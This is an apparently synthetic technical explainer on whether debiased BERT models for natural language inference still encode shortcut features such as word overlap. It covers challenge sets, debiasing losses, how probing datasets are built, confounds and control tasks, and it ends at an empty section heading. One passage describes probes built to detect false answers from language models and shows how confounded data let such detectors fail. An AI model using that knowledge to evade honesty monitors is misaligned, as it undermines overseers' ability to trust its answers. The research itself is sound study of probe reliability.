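# Testing whether a debiased model still encodes a shortcut feature: probe accuracy, compression and their limits

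## Shortcut features, debiasing and the question a probe answers

A shortcut feature is a property of a model's input that predicts the correct label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Models often come to depend on such features because doing so lowers the training loss. Debiasing means changing the training data or the training objective so that predictions depend less on a shortcut feature. A debiased model usually does better on data where the shortcut fails, but its internal activations may still encode the shortcut feature. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from those activations. Most of this research concerns BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, and the task of natural language inference.

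### Word overlap as a shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical error. A BERT model trained on this task concludes that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The target feature, the property that determines the correct label, is who followed whom, and the shortcut feature is word overlap.

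The shortcut usually gives the right label in the training data. MNLI, a standard training set for the task, has 392,702 sentence pairs, with hypotheses written by crowd workers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis and the label is entailment, against 261 such pairs with another label. Entailment is therefore the label for about 90% of these overlapping pairs. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A model can handle those pairs by learning a second shortcut, from negation to contradiction, without giving up the first.

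In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) locate the bias in the relation between the feature and the label, rather than in the feature itself: sentence pairs with overlap may be just as common in new data, but the probability of entailment given overlap is different there. They add that such features often carry meaning the task needs, so removing them entirely could hurt the model.

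### What the challenge sets measure

Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so the same shortcuts work on both. To see whether a model depends on word overlap, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set in which the premise always contains every word of the hypothesis but the correct answer is entailment for only half the pairs. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. In some pairs the hypothesis only shares words with the premise, in others it is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the rest it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

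BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS pairs whose sentences merely share words, it scored 95% where entailment was correct and 16% where it was not, with chance at 50%. On pairs that swap subject and object, as the lawyer and judge pair does, it scored 0%. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of answer, so sentence difficulty does not explain BERT's lopsided errors. Later results also need to be split by answer, because a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS overall. An average of 60% can hide almost complete failure on the half where entailment is wrong, which is the half that tests the shortcut.

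FEVER-Symmetric serves a similar purpose for fact verification, where a model reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that a BERT model that saw only the claims of the FEVER dataset reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The wording of the claims helped predict the label. For example, 83% of the training occurrences of "did not" came with the label "refutes". For each original pair, they therefore wrote a second pair with the same label and a contrary fact. "Tim Roth is an English actor", with evidence that he is English, is matched with a claim that he is American and evidence that he is. Crossing the two claims with the two pieces of evidence yields four pairs, in which each claim appears once with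 supporting and once with refuting evidence, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than 50%. BERT's accuracy was 86.2% on the supported and refuted pairs of the FEVER development set and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data like these, where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. A low score is good evidence that the model's predictions follow the shortcut. A high score is evidence that they do not, at least on those inputs, but it does not show how the model reaches its answers. McCoy and colleagues found that their BERT model failed every subject-object swap, although earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some distinction between subject and object. They concluded that the information was most likely in the model and that training on MNLI had not tied it to the inference task.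 Similarly, a debiased model could still encode a shortcut that its predictions no longer follow.

### Encoder, output layer and probe

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, make the question precise by cutting the model in two:

$$f(x) = F(R(x))$$

Here the encoder $R$ turns the input $x$ into a vector of activations, the representation $R(x)$, and the output layer $F$ turns that vector into a prediction. In their BERT models, $R(x)$ is the vector the network computes for a special marker at the start of the input, and $F$ is the classifier on top.

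To build a probe, researchers freeze the encoder and compute $R(x)$ for many sentence pairs. They give each pair a new label $P(x)$, for instance 1 if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. They then train the probe $g$ to predict $P(x)$ from the vectors alone, without using the entailment labels. If $g$ does well on pairs it has not seen, then $R(x)$ carries information about overlap in a form that kind of classifier can use. Mendelson and Belinkov use a linear probe, which does little more than take a weighted sum of the activations.

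The split shows that predictions can become unbiased in two ways. For example, an encoder's representation might have just two numbers, $t$ for the target feature and $s$ for the shortcut, and the output layer might score entailment as $w_t t + w_s s$. Training could drive $w_s$ to zero, so that the output layer ignores $s$, or it could change the encoder so that the representation no longer contains $s$. If $w_t is the same in both cases, the two models give identical answers to every input, so no challenge set can distinguish them. A probe can distinguish them because it can read $s$ directly from the first representation, but can recover $s$ from the second only to the extent that $s$ can be predicted from $t$.

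Knowing which weights changed is not enough to tell whether a debiased model has lost a shortcut feature or only stopped using it. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, debiased a trained BERT model by switching off some of its encoder weights and leaving the output layer unchanged, which raised accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to as much as 68.7%. The encoder could still have kept the information about word overlap but moved it to a part of the representation that the output layer ignores.

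### Three debiasing objectives

The methods that raised this question date from 2019 to 2021, and all use a bias-only model, a weak classifier whose only input is the shortcut. For word overlap, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, gave it features such as whether the premise contains all the hypothesis words and what share of tokens the two sentences have in common. Here $b$ and $p$ are the label probabilities from the bias-only model and the main model, and $b_y$ and $p_y$ are the probabilities they give to the correct label $y$. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. Debiasing uses $b$ to change that loss, and after training only the main model makes predictions.

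**Product of experts** multiplies the two sets of probabilities label by label and rescales the result to sum to one:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad L = -\log \hat{p}_y$$

This loss updates only the main model's weights. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, justify the product with Bayes' rule. If the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label, then the probability of a label given the whole input is proportional to its probability given the rest, times its probability given the shortcut, divided by its base rate. The base rate drops out when the classes are equally common, as in MNLI. Since the bias-only model already supplies the probability given the shortcut, the main model should learn the probability given the rest of the input.

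**Debiased focal loss**, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, leaves the probabilities alone and puts a weight on each example:

$$L = -(1 - b_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

The loss gives an example less weight the better the bias-only model does on it. The focusing parameter $\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight falls. At $\gamma = 0$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ by default. *BLIND* (2022) later applied the same loss to social bias.

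This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate the two losses. The premise is "the lawyer followed the judge and the clerk" and the hypothesis is "the lawyer followed the clerk". Every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so the overlap shortcut predicts entailment, which is the correct label. The bias-only model assigns 0.90 to entailment and 0.05 to each of the other two labels, while a half-trained main model assigns 0.60 to entailment and 0.20 to each of the others.

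- Ordinary training gives a loss of $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$.
- For product of experts, the products are 0.54, 0.01 and 0.01. Rescaled, entailment gets $0.54/0.56 = 0.964$, and the loss is 0.036.
- For debiased focal loss the weight is $(1-0.90)^2 = 0.01$, and the loss is 0.005.

The size of the gradient on the main model's raw score for entailment also shrinks, from 0.40 in ordinary training to 0.036 with product of experts and 0.004 with debiased focal loss. The next case gives both models the original pair, "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer", where the correct label is neutral, and assumes that their probabilities stay the same.

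| Loss on the example | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, label entailment | 0.51 | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Overlap, label neutral | 1.61 | 4.03 | 1.45 |

Ordinary training weighs the second pair about three times as heavily as the first, and both debiasing losses weigh it more than a hundred times as heavily, which is how a few hundred exceptions can outweigh a couple of thousand pairs that fit the shortcut. He and colleagues show that with product of experts, the gradient vanishes when the bias-only model is certain and correct, so the main model learns nothing from the example, and that training proceeds as usual when the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly.

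The vanishing gradient has a price, since the main model gets almost no practice on a large share of its data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed **confidence regularization** to avoid this. They first train a teacher, a model of the same architecture as the main one, in the ordinary way, and record its label probabilities $q$ for every training example. Then they flatten those probabilities according to how well the bias-only model does on the example:

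$$s_j = \frac{q_j^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_k q_k^{\,1-b_y}}, \qquad L = -\sum_j s_j \log p_j$$

The main model trains on the flattened targets $s$ instead of the original labels. These targets stay close to the teacher's probabilities when $b_y$ is near 0 and become close to uniform when $b_y$ is near 1. In the example above, a teacher that gives entailment 0.95 and splits the rest evenly produces a target of only 0.42 for entailment. The main model gives entailment 0.60, which is above the target, so training lowers it. The method uses every example without rewarding confidence that overlap alone could justify.

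All three methods raised out-of-distribution accuracy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report that accuracy on HANS rose from 61.9% to 66.3% with product of experts and 69.3% with debiased focal loss, while MNLI accuracy fell by about half a point or less. On FEVER-Symmetric, BERT's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 66.3% with product of experts and 64.0% with debiased focal loss. Utama and colleagues, using their own bias-only model, raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% with confidence regularization and 69.2% with product of experts. Product of experts lowered accuracy on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points, while confidence regularization did not lower it. Confidence regularization needs enough training examples that cannot be solved with the shortcut. On a set of paired Quora questions, where overlap features alone are enough to solve almost 80% of the training data, it raised accuracy on the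 hard non-paraphrases only from 9.8% to 19.8%.

Later variants did not require naming the shortcut in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) used a very small BERT as the bias-only model, on the assumption that such a small network picks up little besides shortcuts. The setup is still in use. In *UNMASK* (2026), which searches for shortcuts automatically, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS from 9.5% to 54.3%, though with a spread of 19 points between training runs. Overlap also still affects newer models and datasets. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models still tend to do worse on inference pairs with less overlap. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new Southeast Asian inference dataset, guessing from overlap alone scored a weighted F1 of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard subset afterwards.

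Data-side methods change the training data and leave the loss formula unchanged. Balancing adds, removes or reweights examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Schuster and colleagues used it to reduce the link between "did not" and "refutes" from 83% to 35%. Scrubbing deletes or masks the shortcut in the input, but this is hard to do for overlap without destroying the sentence. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of examples, minimally edited so that the correct label changes but the shortcut stays.

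The three loss formulas depend on the main model's predictions and do not refer to $R(x)$, so either the encoder or the output layer could do the adjusting. An experiment by Clark and colleagues shows that training can even favor keeping the shortcut. They started each hypothesis with a token that usually matched the label and ended it with one that marked whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model received only the first token. On test pairs marked "unreliable", a main model trained with product of experts gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, where a model that ignored the token would give about 33%. The main model was offsetting the bias-only model's prediction in advance. To do that it had to use the first token, and since the output layer receives only $R(x)$, the token's information had to be in the representation.

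Mendelson and Belinkov report that work on debiasing methods before 2021 had assumed that better out-of-distribution accuracy meant more robust features inside the model. But in most of their probing experiments, the shortcut was easier to extract after debiasing than before. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* that the methods adjust how likely each label is given the shortcut, but do not remove the shortcut from the representation.

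## Building the probing dataset

A probing dataset pairs each frozen representation with a label for the shortcut feature. In the notation of Mendelson and Belinkov, it is

$$D_P = \{(R(x), P(x)) \mid x \in X\}$$

where $X$ is a set of sentence pairs. The dataset omits the entailment labels, but they can still affect what a probe learns.

### Defining the property as a rule

A program can compute $P(x)$ from the text, so nobody has to annotate the pairs by hand. Mendelson and Belinkov wrote three rules for a premise $p$ and a hypothesis $h$:

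- Negation: $P(x) = 1$ if $h$ contains a word from a list of 27. The list has "no", "not", "nobody", "never", "nothing", "none", "empty", "neither" and "cannot", plus 18 words ending in "n't".
- Overlap: $P(x) = 1$ if every word of $h$ occurs in $p$, in any order.
- Subsequence: $P(x) = 1$ if $h$ is a subsequence of $p$.

The premise "the lawyer followed the judge" with the hypothesis "the judge followed the lawyer" gets a 1 for overlap and a 0 for the other two features. The premise "the lawyer and the judge slept" with the hypothesis "the judge slept" gets a 1 for both overlap and subsequence.

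These rules are crude. The negation rule treats a double negative like a single one and ignores negation in the premise, as Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge. It also doesn't count "without" or "hardly" as negation. The overlap rule labels a hypothesis 0 even if it shares nine of its ten words with the premise, although a model might well treat that pair as overlapping. A fourth rule, for hypotheses that are complete grammatical units of the premise, was dropped because MNLI has too few such pairs.

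Hand-written rules also cover only the shortcuts someone has thought of. The automatic search in *UNMASK* found three variants of overlap and the negation pattern, but also a link between hypothesis length and the neutral label. The same search shows that models don't always use a strong pattern in the data as a shortcut. Having "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten, but neither of the two model types tested depended on this pattern.

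### Balancing the classes

Mendelson and Belinkov kept all the pairs with the property, which are the minority in every dataset they used, and drew an equal number from the rest. Guessing therefore always scores 50%, and the result does not depend on how common the shortcut is. Besides MNLI and FEVER, they used SNLI, an older inference dataset of about 570,000 pairs.

| Property | Source | Training | Validation | Test |
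|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | SNLI | 25,104 | 484 | 456 |
| Negation | MNLI | 126,232 | 3,180 | 3,246 |
| Negation | FEVER | 19,874 | 2,180 | none |
| Overlap | SNLI | 35,388 | 734 | 732 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 18,542 | 518 | 464 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 4,438 | 234 | 226 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 5,432 | 202 | 154 |

Small differences in accuracy are hard to detect with the smallest test sets. At a measured accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points for 154 pairs and about one point for the 3,246 negation pairs.

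The sizes also show that the details of a rule can greatly change how many pairs it selects. Half of the 18,542 training pairs for overlap on MNLI, or 9,271, must be overlapping pairs, but McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419 in the same source. The two papers evidently applied the rule differently, perhaps in how they handled punctuation, capital letters or repeated words.

### Choosing the layer and token

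A transformer such as BERT computes a vector for every token at every layer, but the probe needs one vector per example. Mendelson and Belinkov use the vector that the output layer receives, which suits a test of what a new output layer could extract from the same encoder.

The best position to probe depends on the question. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) includes coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to, as one of its tasks. For that task, it masked the pronouns and probed the vector of the profession word, such as "physician". In larger language models, the best layer is often in the middle. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell true answers from false ones and, for most of them, used the earliest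 layer with the best score on held-out validation data. Its own probe used the token that marks the end of the model's turn, which is identical in every example and carries little meaning of its own.

Small errors in preparing the input can invalidate a probe's results. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the software inserted the start marker twice for one model, and the probe scored no better than chance. Removing the duplicate changed the selected layer and the score.

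After fixing the layer and token, researchers use the same pairs and the same kind of probe for every model they compare.

### The three reference models

A probe's score on a debiased model means little without scores from other encoders to compare it with. Mendelson and Belinkov used three encoders with the BERT architecture for comparison: one with random weights, one only pretrained on general text, and one fine-tuned on the task without debiasing.

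The random model gives the probe's accuracy on an untrained encoder. This is often above 50%, because even an untrained network's representations retain some information about the input words. The difference between the random and pretrained models measures the effect of pretraining, and the difference between the pretrained and fine-tuned models measures the effect of training on the flawed task data. For overlap on MNLI, probe accuracy was 59.7% for the random model, 77.4% for the pretrained model and 88.8% for the fine-tuned model. Only the difference between the fine-tuned and debiased models measures the effect of debiasing, so if a debiased model scored 90%, debiasing would account for about one point of that score. Fine-tuned models also vary from run to run, so Mendelson and Belinkov trained each kind with five random seeds.

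The random model is not always a lower bound, although they describe it as one. In their tests of general linguistic properties, sentence length was easier to extract from the random model than from the pretrained or fine-tuned one. Orgad and colleagues found that the gender of a biography's subject was easier to extract from a randomly initialised RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, than from a RoBERTa fine-tuned to predict the person's occupation. Training can discard surface information that an untrained network preserves.

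### When the probe reads the task label

The main confound is the task label, which by definition correlates with the shortcut feature. Fine-tuning teaches the encoder to represent the label, so a probe can predict the shortcut from the label alone. Balancing the classes does not prevent this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely correlated with the intended one.

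In a balanced set of 1,000 pairs, about 90% of the overlapping pairs would be entailment, based on McCoy and colleagues' count. For illustration, we assume that 30% of the other pairs are also entailment.

| | Entailment | Not entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 450 | 50 |
| Not overlapping | 150 | 350 |

Now suppose that the encoder represents the task label perfectly and contains nothing else about overlap. A probe that answers "overlapping" for every entailment pair and "not overlapping" for every other pair is right 450 + 350 = 800 times, which is 80%. In general, if a share $a$ of the pairs with the property and a share $b$ of the pairs without it have the associated label, this strategy scores

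$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

A researcher who compared 80% with the 50% for guessing would conclude, wrongly, that the encoder had kept the shortcut.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma deliberately produced this error in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect contradiction in MNLI using only pairs without negation words, so that negation could not help it predict the label. They then probed for negation on datasets that differed in $\kappa$, the share of examples in which the task label and the property agree. In the table above, $\kappa$ is 0.8. The probe scored about 50% at $\kappa = 0.5$, where the label carries no information about negation. Its accuracy rose with $\kappa$, although the encoder was the same.

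Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for the shortcut can also use the label, even when the representation contains the shortcut itself in a clean form. Their result concerns linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the examples nearest to it. If the label feature happens to predict the shortcut correctly for those nearest examples, training gives it some weight because doing so widens the margin.

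In a small made-up dataset, each representation has two numbers, the shortcut $s$ and the label feature $t$. Two examples with the property lie at $(s, t) = (1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and two without it lie at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The sign of $s$ alone classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights $s$ and $t$ equally also classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1.41. Training selects the mixed probe because its margin is larger, even though the label feature doesn't improve accuracy.

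Leakage of this kind inflates the scores of all fine-tuned models, so it can explain part of the gap between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model. It explains less well why a score would rise further after debiasing. An ordinary model that follows the overlap shortcut predicts entailment for nearly all overlapping pairs. A debiased model should do so less often, so a probe that read only its predictions would be worse at detecting overlap.

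### Separating the shortcut from the label

The simplest remedy is to probe within one label. If every pair in the probing dataset is entailment, the correct label is constant, so it cannot help the probe predict the shortcut feature. Mendelson and Belinkov report that splitting their datasets by label showed the same trends as the full sets, though they give no separate figures. However, using one label leaves less data. The 261 exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted, for instance, are too few to train and test a probe reliably.

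Alternatively, researchers can keep all the labels and remove the correlation by drawing equal numbers from the four cells of the table. The smallest cell has 50 pairs, so 200 of the 1,000 remain, and the accuracy of a probe that reads only the label falls to 50%. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues probed for gender on biographies in which each profession had as many women as men.

When that much data can't be spared, accuracy on the exceptions is a useful check. The label-reading probe gets all 200 exceptions in the table wrong, while a probe that reads overlap does equally well on exceptions and other pairs. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a score, $|1 - A/A^*|$, where $A$ is the probe's accuracy on the exceptions and $A^*$ is the accuracy on the same exceptions of a probe trained on examples with only one label. A score of 0 means the two probes do equally well, and the label-reading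 probe scores 1 because it gets every exception wrong.

Research on lie detection shows how much the composition of a dataset can matter. Von Klinski and colleagues asked language models factual questions, sometimes with an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. At first, all the false answers and none of the true ones came with such an instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, one earlier probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Their own probe, whose training data included questions the model had been told to answer wrongly, scored 0.98 in both tests.

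However, decorrelation removes only the confounds researchers have identified. On a different model, one probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confounds almost perfectly, but scored 0.17 when both kinds of answer followed the same instruction.

Conditional probing keeps all the data and subtracts what the label explains. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train two probes to predict the same property. One receives a baseline $B$ joined to the representation, and the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros:

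$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R(x)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

Perf is the probe's performance on test data. Hewitt and colleagues used word embeddings as the baseline $B$, but when probing for a shortcut feature, $B$ can be the task label. In the example above, the second probe scores 80%. If the first probe also scores 80%, the representation adds nothing about overlap beyond the label. If it scores 95%, the representation adds 15 percentage points.

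Conditional probing differs from the more common practice of training one probe on $R(x)$ and another on $B$, then subtracting the second accuracy from the first. Suppose a representation contains a single number: +1 for an overlapping pair that is not entailment, −1 for an entailment pair without overlap, and 0 for all other pairs. A probe given only this number can predict overlap with at most 65% accuracy, 15 points below a probe given only the label, so subtraction scores the representation at −15 points or lower. A probe given both the number and the label can identify overlap perfectly, so conditional probing credits the representation with 20 points.

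If performance is the negative cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates a conditional information:

$$I_V(R \to P \mid B) = H_V(P \mid B) - H_V(P \mid B, R)$$

Here $V$ is the family of allowed probes, such as all linear ones, and $H_V$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach. In a balanced set, the property has 1 bit of uncertainty. With the numbers in the table, knowing the label reduces this to 0.70 bits, so a representation can add at most 0.70 bits.

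The baseline can include more than the label. A short hypothesis is more likely than a long one to have all its words in the premise, so a probe for overlap may partly be detecting length. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model saw test questions in training, proposes as a control the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples.

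### Splitting by item

A probe can also succeed by memorising items if only a few distinct ones carry the property and the same ones occur in the training and test data. In Orgad and colleagues' coreference task, the property was the gender stereotypically associated with a profession. A probe trained on "nurse" labelled female can correctly classify the vector for "nurse" in the test data without using any gender information in it. Orgad and colleagues therefore added professions to the training data gradually, so that the validation data always included professions the probe had not been trained on.

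Such repetition is common. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for probing grammatical and semantic properties of words and phrases. In one part-of-speech dataset, 98% of the test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same label. Removing repeated items from the test sets lowered accuracy more for random encoders than for pretrained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. In those datasets, memorisation had inflated the random encoders' accuracy more, which hid part of the benefit of pretraining.

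The remedy is to split the data by item, so that all examples of one word, person or profession are on the same side. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested its probes only on words absent from their training data. Related forms have to stay together too. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant of the same word in the training data, and grouping the variants lowered the median accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841. If each example contains two words, both must be on the same side, and *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) discards examples whose words fall on different sides.

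The size of the effect depends on the probe. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared random splits with splits by person on questions about scientists. Under splits by person, AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.908 for one method on a Llama model. It fell from 0.904 to 0.765 for a small neural network, although the evaluation procedure also changed in another way.

Leakage can also push scores down. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example in the training set and the other in the test set, where the probe gave it the label of the training example. Accuracy was 24%, well below chance, and rose to 56% when each pair stayed on the same side of the split. Counterfactually augmented data and sets like FEVER-Symmetric contain similar pairs, which also need to be kept together.

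Among the shortcuts in language inference, a probe is most likely to memorise particular words when the shortcut is negation, because the list of negation words has only 27 entries. Mendelson and Belinkov kept the original splits of their source datasets, so the same negation words can occur in both the training and test data. These splits are enough to test whether the representation reveals the presence of listed words, which is what the shortcut consists of. Showing that the encoder represents negation in general would require training the probe on some of the words and testing it on others. The overlap shortcut can involve any vocabulary, so a probe for it gains little from memorising particular words.

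## What probe accuracy shows and where it misleads

A probe's held-out accuracy is the share of unseen examples it labels correctly. It estimates how often that kind of classifier, trained on that much data, would recover the property from similar new inputs. High accuracy on a well-built dataset is good evidence that a representation encodes the property. It is much weaker evidence of which of two representations encodes the property more clearly, a comparison that debiasing studies need.

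### Accuracy near the ceiling

On MNLI, probes for word overlap were between 90.9% and 93.6% accurate on Mendelson and Belinkov's eight debiased models, against 88.8% on the ordinary fine-tuned model. The test set had 464 pairs, so the debiased models differed by at most about 13 pairs. Each model's score also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.6 points. The scores were closer together on SNLI, at 93.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned model and between 92.6% and 94.6% for the debiased ones.

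A probe can easily decode a strong shortcut from almost any model trained on the flawed data, so even a large change in the encoder can move probe accuracy by only a few points. The rise from 88.8% to 93.6% is only 4.8 points, but it removes over 40% of the probe's errors.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much training data a probe needed or how much probability it gives the correct label. One probe might reach 92% after 200 training pairs, while another needs 18,000 to reach the same accuracy. Two probes can also have the same accuracy even if one gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.6. In both examples, the property is easier to read in the first case.

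### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score may also reflect what the probe itself has learned. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with meaningless labels. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built on recurrent networks, on part-of-speech tagging. This task assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they picked a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word. If they picked the adverb tag for "walk", for example, they labeled "walk" an adverb in every sentence.

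Linguistic knowledge doesn't help a probe predict the control task's random labels, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its label. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also appear in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or more hidden layers between input and output. The MLPs in this table have one hidden layer.

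| Representation and probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 1, MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 1, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The linear probe and the large MLP predict real tags equally well, but the MLP could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made memorising harder. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not help. The ranking of ELMo's two layers also depends on the measure. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy, but layer 2 has much higher selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from layer 1 and the probe uses it as a clue to the tag.

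Accuracy can even be higher for random labels than for real ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the experiment with a probe of two hidden layers and included ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context. On that layer, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. The random tag depends only on the word, whereas a real tag can also depend on the sentence, since "walk" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Judged by accuracy, layer 0 encodes the random tags better than the real ones, but codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, gives the opposite ranking.

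Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task is partly true. The probe learns the list of random tags itself, but it needs the representation to identify the words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that uses prompts to read properties from a language model. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite. Low selectivity alone therefore does not show whether the probe is powerful or the representation makes words easy to recognise.

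Control tasks also need to be adapted for a shortcut such as overlap, which is a property of a pair of sentences. Almost every pair is unique, so a probe trained on random labels for whole pairs would learn nothing that applies to the test set. Every probe would score about 50% on this control, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus 50. A useful control keeps some structure that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC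 of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A comparable control for overlap would shuffle the labels among hypotheses of equal length, which would show how well a probe can do using length alone.

### High scores from untrained encoders

Probes can do almost as well on encoders with random weights as on trained ones. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) froze an untrained recurrent network and trained an MLP probe on its activations. The probe's accuracy came within 3 points of the result for their best trained model on part-of-speech tagging, and within 8 points on a harder task with 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

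The gap between the trained models and the untrained network depended on how much data the probe had. When Zhang and Bowman kept only 1% of the probe's training sentences, the best trained model lost 2 points on the first task and 9 on the second. The untrained network fell below every trained model, and below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that with plenty of data the probe memorises which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single activation vector, and the untrained network did better at this than any trained model.

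Five years later, Ray Choudhury and Kalra traced much of the problem to test items that a probe could have memorised. On the Penn Treebank, a standard tagging dataset, an MLP probe had scored about 83% with an untrained BERT and 97% with a pretrained one. After they removed test items that had occurred in training with only one label, the MLP probe scored 48.8% with the untrained BERT and 84.3% with the pretrained one, while a linear probe scored 24.8% and 83.3%.

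The filter removes about 97% of that test set, so these figures come from only about 1,600 words that are new or that had more than one tag in training. Memorisation also does not explain every case. On predicting whether a grammatical dependency links two words, the untrained encoder still scored 80.1% on the filtered items, compared with 86.7% for BERT.

Shortcut probing on language inference suffers less from this problem, since sentence pairs seldom recur. Probe accuracy on overlap differs by 29 points between Mendelson and Belinkov's random and fine-tuned encoders, so it does distinguish an untrained encoder from a trained one here. But it fails to correctly rank models that have all been fine-tuned on the same data.

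### The dispute over probe size

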